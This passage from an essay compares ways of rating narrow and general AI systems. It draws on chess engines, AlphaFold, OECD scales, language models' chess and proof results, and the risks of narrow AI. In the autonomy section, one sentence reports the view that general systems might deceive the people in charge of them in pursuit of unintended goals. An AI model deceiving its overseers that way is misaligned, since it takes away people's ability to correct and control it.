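Chess needn't have a tiny weight, however, because K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but this number can be large. Suppose a machine has chess built in, starts it with a one-bit program, and needs at least 100 extra bits for anything else. Chess then has a weight of one half, all other environments together have almost none, and Deep Blue scores close to the maximum. *Ethical Artificial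 Intelligence* (2014) points out that choosing a suitable machine can make the score depend almost entirely on any single environment. One possible remedy it mentions is to use the machine with the fewest internal states.

Nobody can calculate a real program's score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) says that a practical test would need to replace K, the length of that shortest program, possibly with a measure that also counts running time. The formula still shows that a purely general standard would put all the level 5 narrow systems near zero, below a simple learner that does slightly better than chance in many easy environments.

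### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can give a program almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the skill alone says little about the program's ability to learn. Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, for each task,

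efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is an average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test differs a lot from what the system has already met.

Deep Blue would score poorly because people built in so much of its chess knowledge. AlphaZero had much less built-in knowledge but needed far more experience, playing about 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Deep Blue is at level 4 of the Levels of AGI table and AlphaZero is at level 5, but neither learned efficiently by human standards.

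Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the program from situations that its developers didn't foresee either. AlphaZero often meets new chess positions, but its developers knew it would play chess and prepared it for that. A harder test would give the program the written rules of a game invented after its developers finished work. AlphaZero's algorithm would probably learn to play well, but only after a programmer had translated the rules into code and someone had paid for the training.

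Morris and colleagues would object that this grades a program's history instead of its capabilities. If a hospital wants to predict a protein's shape, it doesn't matter how many examples AlphaFold needed. But the program's training matters for what it can do next, and Morris and colleagues accept this for general systems, which must be able to learn new skills.

### Superhuman programs at level 2 of 5

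In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and vision. Each scale runs from level 1 (abilities trivial for current AI) to level 5 (everything people can do). The scales cover all kinds of AI, and the ratings describe the best systems as of November 2024.

The experts put three kinds of symbolic program at level 2 on the problem-solving scale, even though they describe these programs as superhuman in narrow fields. Planners find a series of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, such as delivering parcels with a given set of trucks. Satisfiability solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Model checkers test whether a chip or program design can ever reach a forbidden state. These programs can deal with far more possibilities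 than a person could check.

The rating is low because the OECD's higher levels require the system to do more of the work that comes before solving a problem. At level 2, someone has already described the problem in the standard terms of a profession. At level 3, the system translates an everyday description into those terms itself. At level 4, it notices which problems need solving in a complicated social setting, and at level 5 it handles messy problems that cross several fields. Solving problems faster or more accurately is not enough to raise the rating, so a planner that outperformed every logistics manager would stay at level 2 until it could understand a customer's complaint.

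Even level 2 looks too high, because the OECD's level 1 already covers precisely defined problems, including planning and scheduling, which fairly describes what planners do. Level 1 also covers diagnosing simple medical problems from test results, so MYCIN probably belongs there too, even though it matched infectious disease specialists at its task.

The vision scale rates specialized systems even lower. Level 1 is for systems that do one task, typically almost perfectly, in a tightly controlled setting. A factory camera that finds every scratched bottle and outperforms all human inspectors would be at level 1 on this scale but at level 5 in the Levels of AGI table.

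AlphaZero does better on the creativity scale, where the experts give it as an example of level 3 because it found surprising and efficient strategies. They put language models at level 2 because their output was often useful but seldom very different from existing human work. AlphaZero's rating seems to depend mainly on surprise, since it doesn't meet the whole definition of level 3, which also includes applying skills to new tasks and combining ideas from different fields.

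### Almost empty profiles

Another approach is to test a system on each of the main human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including general knowledge, working memory, reasoning and speed. Each is worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. The test leaves out specialised know-how because it is meant to measure the abilities that most educated people share.

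"A Definition of AGI" doesn't score any chess engine, but Stockfish would get about 0 percent. It can't read a question, remember a story or recognise a photograph. The reasoning tests include planning, but they use new kinds of problem, and Stockfish can plan only chess moves. AlphaFold would also get about 0 percent, for similar reasons.

A pocket calculator would probably do slightly better than both. Fast and accurate arithmetic is one of ten parts of the speed ability, so it should be worth about 1 percent. The calculator might also earn part of the 2 percent for arithmetic under mathematics, though the tests include word problems. Morris and colleagues don't count a calculator as AI, yet it would probably rank above two of their three examples of superhuman narrow AI. A grammar checker could earn a fraction of the marks for English usage.

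Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities but don't add up the results. Stockfish's profile would be empty except perhaps under problem solving, which includes problems in particular fields. Even there, chess would be one task among many. This profile describes Stockfish well, but every other chess program, good or bad, would have nearly the same one.

This table applies four scales to the same programs. "Inferred" marks a rating that follows from a scale's published criteria but is not stated in the paper that defines the scale.

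| System | Levels of AGI table | Generality, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | OECD scales | Score by Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Level 0 | G.1 (inferred) | Problem solving 1, if it counts as AI (inferred) | 1–3% (inferred) |
| MYCIN | Level 2 (inferred) | G.1 (inferred) | Problem solving 1 (inferred) | About 0% (inferred) |
| Symbolic planners | Level 5 (inferred) | G.1 or G.2 (inferred) | Problem solving 2 | About 0% (inferred) |
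| AlphaGo | Level 4 | G.1 | Problem solving 1 or 2 (inferred) | About 0% (inferred) |
| Stockfish | Level 5 | G.1 (inferred) | Problem solving 1 or 2 (inferred) | About 0% (inferred) |
| AlphaZero | Level 5 | G.1 or G.2 (inferred) | Creativity 3 | About 0% (inferred) |
| AlphaFold 3 | Level 5 (inferred from AlphaFold 2) | G.2 (inferred) | Problem solving 1 or 2 (inferred) | About 0% (inferred) |
| ChatGPT | Level 1, general column | G.3 (GPT-3.5) | Language 3 (GPT-4o) | 27% (GPT-4), 57% (GPT-5) |

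### Language models at chess

General models can be compared directly with specialists when both do the same task. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only language model tested that played better than the average Chess.com user, whose rating is 611. Newer models are much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several of these models play 32 games each against eight chess engines and estimated the models' ratings on the scale of Lichess, another chess website.

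| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master (the title below international master) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

According to the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 18 percent against the median FIDE master. It would beat most online players, so it might be at level 3 if they all count as skilled adults, but it is far from superhuman. In a test, it avoided serious mistakes in 89 percent of 1,000 positions from human games. A strong opponent needs only one serious mistake to win, and at that rate Gemini would make about four in a 40-move game.

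Later models have improved further. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. In the chess table of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads 39 models with a rating of 1648, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 1437. Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview both have 1315. These ratings look low because the weakest model is fixed at 0, so they can't be compared directly with human ratings.

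Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a rough link between the two lists. Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 points ahead of it in Game Arena, and adding that lead to Gemini 3.1 Pro's Lichess rating of 2201 gives 2534, which would be just below the median international master. This estimate assumes that both studies ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in much the same way and that a lead over other language models carries over to games against people, so it could easily be wrong by a hundred points or more. The error would have to be much larger than that for Gemini 4 Carbon to be superhuman.

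*Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns that ratings of chess language models can't be fairly compared across papers, because researchers use different opponents and rating systems. For example, *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates a chess-trained model at 2630 and describes it as stronger than about 90 percent of grandmasters, but 2630 is below the median grandmaster on the Lichess scale. That model is built like a general language model, but its chess training makes it a narrow system, so a program's design doesn't determine whether it belongs in the narrow or the general column.

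*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes an odd exception to the slow start of language models at chess. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which predates o3, played at an estimated rating of 1700 by predicting the next move directly, without written reasoning.

### Mathematical proofs

General models have achieved more in mathematics than in chess. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof by the company's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses these proofs and describes a new algorithm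 for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three researchers who published the algorithm credit its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that also writes emails and plays chess.

Proving one famous conjecture doesn't make a system superhuman at mathematics, since a human, Andrew Wiles, proved Fermat's Last Theorem after everyone else had failed for more than 350 years. Progress on a broad range of problems is better evidence. In October OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt. Its success rate was only about 9 percent, but these were research problems, and no mathematician could make progress on so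 many in a lifetime.

The model's progress on a large collection of open problems is superhuman, but this doesn't show that it beats every mathematician at every part of the job, such as choosing worthwhile questions.

The ability profiles hardly reflect this achievement. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full 10 percent for mathematics, which they test only up to calculus, so a model that settles famous conjectures can't score any higher there. In their general column, Morris and colleagues grade a model by its minimum performance over most tasks, so a model that is superhuman at mathematics but below grandmaster level at chess gets no credit for the mathematics unless it also does well at most other things.

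Performance also varies among professional skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI. It scored 164 on the group's software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167.

### Who earns the level when a model uses a tool

A language model could become superhuman at chess immediately by sending each position to Stockfish and playing the move it returns. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a test without the tools wouldn't show how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too. On this view, Stockfish counts towards the abilities of a model that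 has it built in, just as the visual system counts towards a person's, so the model is superhuman at chess.

They acknowledge that a drawback is that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the software around it, and compare this to concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also say people should have the same tools, which removes the advantage because people can run Stockfish and AlphaFold too.

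Removing the tool seems like an easy way to measure its contribution. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with an early version of QUEEN, a small language model connected to the network of a strong chess engine. The language model reads the network's internal signals, chooses a move and explains it. It was rated 1782 with the network and 514 without it. They give a rating of 514 to a program that loses all 32 games.

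The result depended on both the chess network and the training that taught the language model to read its signals. When the researchers kept the network but left out this training, the rating also fell to 514. Neither part helped without the other, so the 1782 points can't sensibly be divided between them. After more training, QUEEN reached 2697, near the median grandmaster. It was still weaker than the chess network alone, but it didn't simply copy the network. In positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from the network's more than half the time.

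A model that only passes positions to Stockfish is a clearer case, since Stockfish alone plays just as well. The model deserves credit for recognising that the task is chess, describing the position correctly and trusting the answer. Researchers can measure these skills separately. *Defining AI Agents* describes a test that counts a response as correct if the model calls the right tools with the right inputs, or calls none if none is needed. Another measure gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. A model with seven good uses, two misuses and one ignored tool scores 4.5 out of 10, or 0.45.

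A model can fail to use a tool it already has. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (*Cognitive Dark Matter*, 2026) asked leading models of late 2025 to write an app for practising simple chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most of their failures came from including impossible positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. In one case, the code had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error, but the model didn't use it for that.

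Tools also improve performance more than breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, effect on the outside world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but they rate both G.3 on generality. Access to Stockfish and AlphaFold would give a model two superhuman skills but would not help it with tasks for which nobody has built a tool.

A model that could build its own specialist programs would be less limited. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The programs then played without help from the models, so the models deserve credit for programming rather than for playing. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best ones, which won 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people.

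## What superhuman performance at one task implies

A program at level 5 in the narrow column outperforms everyone at one task. People have drawn four conclusions from such results: that general AI is getting closer, that programs will soon overtake people at other tasks, that enough narrow programs together would make a superintelligence, and that narrow programs are safer than general systems. The rating alone supports none of these, though there is other evidence for some of them.

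### Chess as a test of general intelligence

Early AI researchers expected a good chess program to show much more than skill at chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The mathematician Claude Shannon had been more careful in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950), writing that skilful machine play would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

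According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after that prediction.

Deep Blue showed that a machine can play top-level chess without the general abilities that strong human players use. It won with fast search and a formula for scoring chess positions, neither of which would help anyone plan a holiday or diagnose an illness. The earlier hopes were still reasonable. Strong human players plan, learn from their mistakes and judge positions they have never seen before, and a machine that needed those abilities to play as well could have used them for other tasks too.

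Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports that Simon and later John McCarthy, another founder of the field, called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. Chess suited the comparison because the numerical ratings used for players also measure the progress of programs. But by 1997 McCarthy was disappointed. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced a little science and some very fast flies. He also pointed out that chess programs depend on each position having few moves worth considering, and many problems outside chess don't limit the options in this way.

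### What game programs gave to general systems

Later game programs have contributed more to general AI than McCarthy's complaint suggests. AlphaZero's successor MuZero learned chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and the same method learned 57 video games. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's learning method to mathematics. It wrote proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker determined whether they were correct, much as the rules of chess determine who has won. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

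Developers now train general language models in a related way, by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this greatly improved the reasoning of its R1 model. It had also tried a search like AlphaZero's, with little success. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, but a language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of options, so there were too many continuations to search. McCarthy's objection therefore applies to AlphaZero's search method, but not to the way it learned.

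The learning method works best on tasks that, like games, have a clear result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Computers can check answers in both fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where they can't.

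AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique that researchers first developed for machine translation. A new level 5 program can therefore result from general progress in AI without contributing much to it.

The value of a narrow success as evidence depends on how the program achieved it. A method that needed little knowledge of the task may work on other tasks, but a chess formula tuned by grandmasters probably won't. Morris and colleagues' grades don't include this information, so AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at level 5, even though AlphaZero is much stronger evidence of what AI could learn to do next.

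### Why one column fills up and the other doesn't

*Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) describes the field's progress as a series of tasks, such as game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis. Programs first did each task crudely, and researchers then refined the programs. Newell regarded the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as recognising things and acquiring knowledge, as almost a separate dimension. Researchers can therefore make steady progress through the tasks without building a system that combines these functions.

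Suppose mental work consists of 1,000 tasks, and engineers build superhuman programs for another 20 of them every year. After 25 years, half of the tasks would have a program at level 5 in the narrow column of the Levels of AGI table. None of the 500 programs would have moved to the general column, because each would still do only one task and couldn't learn another.

Filling the narrow column may not be very hard. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that developers can probably find a way to score nearly any discrete, well-defined task and then train a narrow system to do it better than people. If he is right, another level 5 program mainly shows that someone found a good way to score a task and thought the training was worth paying for. The remaining tasks would be those nobody knows how to score, such as deciding which problem a company should work on, and a general system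 has to do many of these.

### How long programs took to overtake people

The second conclusion is that a program that reaches the level of a poor human performer should soon overtake the best one. This would follow if, as Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence*, the difference between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on the scale of possible minds.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected historical cases that can test this idea. For each task, it looked for the years when a program first matched a human beginner and when one first matched or beat the best people. These points correspond roughly to levels 1 and 5 in the Levels of AGI table, but the definitions vary.

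| Task | Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program rated about 800, in 1957 | An engine's rating passes the highest human rating, in 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | A program good enough to show on television, in about 1956 | Chinook draws six games with the world champion, in 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Programs better than beginners, by 1987 at the latest | AlphaGo's results of 2017 | Over 30 years |
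| StarCraft | Beginner level | High professional level | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing an eye disease from photographs | Just below the level of experts | Expert level | About 10 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Better than the median of five untrained people, in 2012 | Better than one trained person, in 2015 | 3 years |

The chess figure depends heavily on how its start and end points are defined. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) bases the end point on ratings rather than Deep Blue's victory, because winning one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player. In 2006 the engine Rybka was rated 2902, when the best human rating was 2851. However, those ratings come from separate lists, so a lead of 51 points means little. If the end point is Deep Blue's victory in 1997, crossing the human range took 40 years. The starting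 point is also uncertain, because it comes from a graph with no stated sources, and another graph puts a machine's rating above 1000 in about 1950.

The dates for the other board games are no more certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the strength of early Go programs, since those programs rarely played in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its data somewhat unreliable, and its end point of six draws doesn't meet the Levels of AGI table's standard for superhuman performance.

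AI crossed the range of human performance fastest at classifying photographs, where the human baseline was also weakest. The test was ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories, and a program had five guesses per picture. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task and got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81 percent. The program that passed their median in 2012 got about 85 percent right. The upper end of the human range was set by a single researcher, who had practised on several hundred pictures and had an error rate of 5.1 percent. A program with an error rate of 4.5 percent overtook him in 2015. Hardly anyone practises this task seriously, so a person who had trained more might have stayed ahead for longer.

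AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for detecting this eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to cover the short remaining distance. The 20-year figure for StarCraft, from AI Impacts (2020), only covers progress up to high professional level, so crossing the full human range took longer.

### What six cases can support

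Six cases are enough to refute the claim that programs always pass through the human range quickly, since in three board games they took 30 years or more. Progress in chess also did not slow at the best human level. By AI Impacts' figures, chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, when they passed the best human rating, and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

The cases are much less useful for predicting how long another task will take. The crossings took from 3 to 49 years, and AI Impacts did not pick the cases at random. By 2020, programs had reached or nearly reached the top human level in all of them. Machine translation, which began in the 1950s and had no agreed finishing date by then, isn't on the list. Leaving out unfinished tasks makes crossings look shorter than they are. To be included, a task also needed good records of both human and program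 performance. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to collect more cases, changed its focus partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

Dates matter as well, because computing has grown much faster in the past decade than before. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the same money buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms add another factor of three. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

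Hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year improves about 400 million-fold in 49 years, the crossing time for chess. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year grows by the same factor in less than nine years. This comparison overstates today's advantage because it leaves out the better algorithms and bigger machines that chess programmers also used. But the rough calculation suggests that a task with a beginner-level program today could take much less time than chess did, even if it is equally hard.

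People who forecast these crossings from experience erred in both directions. Simon's prediction for chess was 30 years too early. After Deep Blue won in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took about 20.

### Faster crossings by language models

Recent data show general models crossing levels of human performance much more quickly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* builds on a method that places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. The lab added groups of people to the scale as if they were models, using published human scores on about ten technical and scientific tests.

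| Human group | Position on the scale | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Educated person from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The models gained about one point every 14 or 15 months, and the forecast extends this trend. Going from average to expert level took less than two and a half years, compared with decades in chess. But the comparison is difficult because most of the human groups had only two to four scores each. The lab also left out eight tests that people find easy and AI models found hard, such as visual puzzles. With these tests included, the average person ranked above the experts, partly because researchers mostly give easy tests to ordinary people and hard ones to specialists.

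A single scale also doesn't show large differences between abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up by the same lab, splits the scale into four. On scientific knowledge, models have passed every human group. In the summer of 2026, the best models were only reaching the level of educated non-specialists on long practical tasks, and had probably passed the average person but not the experts on abstract puzzles. The lab expects them to reach expert level on those puzzles in 2027.

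These dates are uncertain too, because only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test and test-taker had a score. In four of the ten runs of the lab's calculation, the models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. Even so, the results clearly show that we can't use superhuman performance in one area to predict when the same model will reach it in another. The models had passed everyone on scientific knowledge, but the lab thinks this mostly reflects how many facts they can recall.

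Past progress in an ability is a better guide to its future progress than comparisons with other abilities. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found almost entirely linear progress by language models on the dimensions it could measure, with no sign of a change in pace. A forecast of when programs will become superhuman at a task should therefore rely on recent results on that task, or on very similar ones, and give little weight to how quickly computers learned chess.

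### Whether narrow skills add up to a superintelligence

Morris and colleagues require an ASI to be superhuman at a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues ask for superhuman ability in virtually all tasks and fields that interest people, and they explicitly rule out AlphaFold and AlphaGo as superhuman in only one field each. (They therefore call AlphaGo superhuman, while Morris and colleagues put it at level 4, although Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.)

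Genewein and colleagues illustrate how an ASI would outdo a large organisation by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* similarly describes a superintelligence as a system that beats all 8 billion people working together for a year.

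By any of these definitions, Stockfish and AlphaFold together are not a superintelligence, and adding a few more programs wouldn't change this. A collection with a superhuman program for every known task is a less clear case. Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities, so they can't reject the collection just for having many parts. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

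Knowing each task separately isn't enough, because many jobs combine several skills. The number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred skills form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Designing a new medicine, for example, requires predicting protein shapes, planning experiments, interpreting strange results and deciding when to give up. A collection of specialists could do this only if some part of it could understand the whole problem and divide it up sensibly.

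The collection would also need to learn tasks that its makers hadn't thought of, since Morris and colleagues require this of every general system. One of its programs could perhaps build new specialists on request, but if it could do this for nearly any task, it would itself have most of the generality that the collection was supposed to replace.

Although Aguirre opposes building AGI, he thinks that limited parts could form a highly general and capable system if someone designs the connections between them. He proposes combining AI programs and ordinary software into systems that people can monitor, with no single part close to AGI.

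### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong goal and that AI researchers should aim for superhuman specialists instead. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

Their best-known argument is about Magnus Carlsen, and it can be set out in four steps:

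1. Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever.
2. Computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.
3. So Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, who are all bad at it.
4. People therefore can't adapt to every task, and human intelligence is specialised, not general.

Chess is easier for a computer than walking or recognising objects. This is hard to notice because people judge difficulty by their own abilities, and evolution made them good at what they needed for survival. Walking and recognising objects therefore seem simple to them, while chess seems profound.

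Step 3 replaces one comparison group with another. Carlsen is at the top among people and near the bottom among modern engines, and neither ranking is more objective. If the standard were perfect play, Stockfish might be bad at chess too. Step 4 has a bigger problem, because it draws a conclusion about breadth from a fact about performance. Someone who plays chess, cooks and learns Portuguese does a wide range of things even if a machine does one of them better. The argument does show that human breadth depends on the standard, since people are good at far fewer tasks if "good" means as good as the best program.

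Hassabis replied on the social network X in December 2025 that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said the brain is general in the sense that, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess and that someone like Carlsen could become so brilliant at it with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed with him.

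Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so what they could learn without those limits is irrelevant. They write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

Both sides can be right. In principle, Carlsen could play exactly like Stockfish by working through its code with pencil and paper, which is enough to make the brain general in Hassabis's sense. But this method would be far too slow for a tournament. Stockfish can examine a million positions in about a second, and if Carlsen managed one an hour, the same number would take him 114 years without sleep.

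The argument for specialists also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on a few tasks, and on this basis they call Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI unachievable. But that average includes countless problems with no pattern, while a general system in the Levels of AGI table needs to do only most of the mental tasks that people do. Many of those tasks have something in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help.

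The practical evidence on whether specialized systems outperform general ones is mixed. AlphaFold, the main example cited for specialization, owes its accuracy to a design specific to proteins, and chess engines are still far ahead of language models. But the models that settled famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 were general. Specialized systems seem to have the advantage when a task is narrow and easy to score, but that advantage may disappear when a task draws on many kinds of knowledge.

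Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is also broader than the word "specialization" suggests. They call it superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can *learn* to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns a new skill, a test Stockfish would fail completely. A system that succeeded would easily meet Morris and colleagues' requirement that general systems can learn new skills. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the name, and about whether to test what a system can already do or how quickly it can learn.

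### Autonomy and the risks of narrow AI

The last conclusion is that a narrow system is safer than a general one, however well it performs. Morris and colleagues partly support this. They expect the risks of every kind of narrow AI to come mostly from human actions, such as accidental or malicious misuse. They associate the most extreme risks with general systems at levels 4 and 5, which might deceive the people in charge of them in pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

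However, "human actions" is a broad category that includes mistakes. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because an engineer hadn't copied new code to one of its eight servers, and old code on that server placed many unwanted orders. The software was very narrow and had no goals of its own, but a person's mistake in deploying it still created a large risk.

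Morris and colleagues also argue that risk depends on how much people let a system do by itself. They therefore grade autonomy separately, from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the AI acts alone. This table leaves out level 0.

| Autonomy level | Example of use | Narrow system needed | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Probably level 2, possibly level 1 | Loss of skill |
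| 2: Consultant | Summarising documents | Probably level 3, possibly level 2 | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | Training with a chess program | Probably level 3 | Treating the AI as a person |
| 4: Expert | Using protein folding to advance science | Possibly level 4 | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | An autonomous personal assistant | None; probably needs general AI at level 4 or 5 | AI pursuing the wrong goals |

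The performance and autonomy levels differ most for chess programs. Stockfish performs at the highest level, yet a player who trains with it uses it at autonomy level 3 and can switch it off at any time. Morris and colleagues stress that better performance makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so a superhuman program can remain a tool.

Protein folding seems out of place at level 4, where the AI leads the work and people guide it or do parts of it. A biologist who uses AlphaFold chooses the protein, submits the sequence and decides what to do with the predicted shape. This is closer to level 2, where the AI plays a substantial part but only when asked. Level 4 would suit a system that also chose the proteins and planned the experiments. The risks in each row also fit the examples only loosely. For example, chess engines share a row with AI companions, but few people are likely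 to become emotionally attached to a chess engine.

Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a stronger case for narrow systems. He points out that nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but people can predict that it will only play chess. General models are less predictable, because they can have abilities their developers neither planned nor expected.

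He therefore sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent their development and encourage "tool AI", which people can reliably control. AlphaGo is one of his examples of the least worrying kind of AI because it is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Under his proposal, developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm those systems cause, even if the developers were not negligent. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive enough, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control.

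A rule like this needs a clear boundary between narrow and general systems, which is hard to draw. Aguirre's list puts chess programs and AlphaFold under narrow AI, but MuZero and GPT-4 under general-purpose AI. MuZero plays board games and simple video games, so most people would probably call it narrow. He also warns that the three properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others.

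Specialised biological models are the most serious objection to treating narrow systems as safe. A model trained on proteins or genetic sequences may do only one thing, and only when asked, but knowledge that helps researchers design a vaccine or medicine can also help someone cause harm. The better the model is at its task, the more useful it is for both purposes. A general chatbot can be trained to refuse suspicious requests, but a model that receives only a sequence has no information about why the user wants the answer.

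Aguirre accepts this point, writing that an expert AI system for virology should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. He compares tools in general to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, also set a stricter rule for biological models. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

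The biological case is compatible with Morris and colleagues' view, since a person would have to misuse the model. But we can learn little about the size of a risk from its source. A narrow system can do fewer kinds of harm than a general one. For example, a chess engine can't write malware, and a protein model can't lie to its operators. How much harm a narrow system can do within its field depends on the field, so a level 5 rating that is reassuring in chess is a reason for more care in virology.
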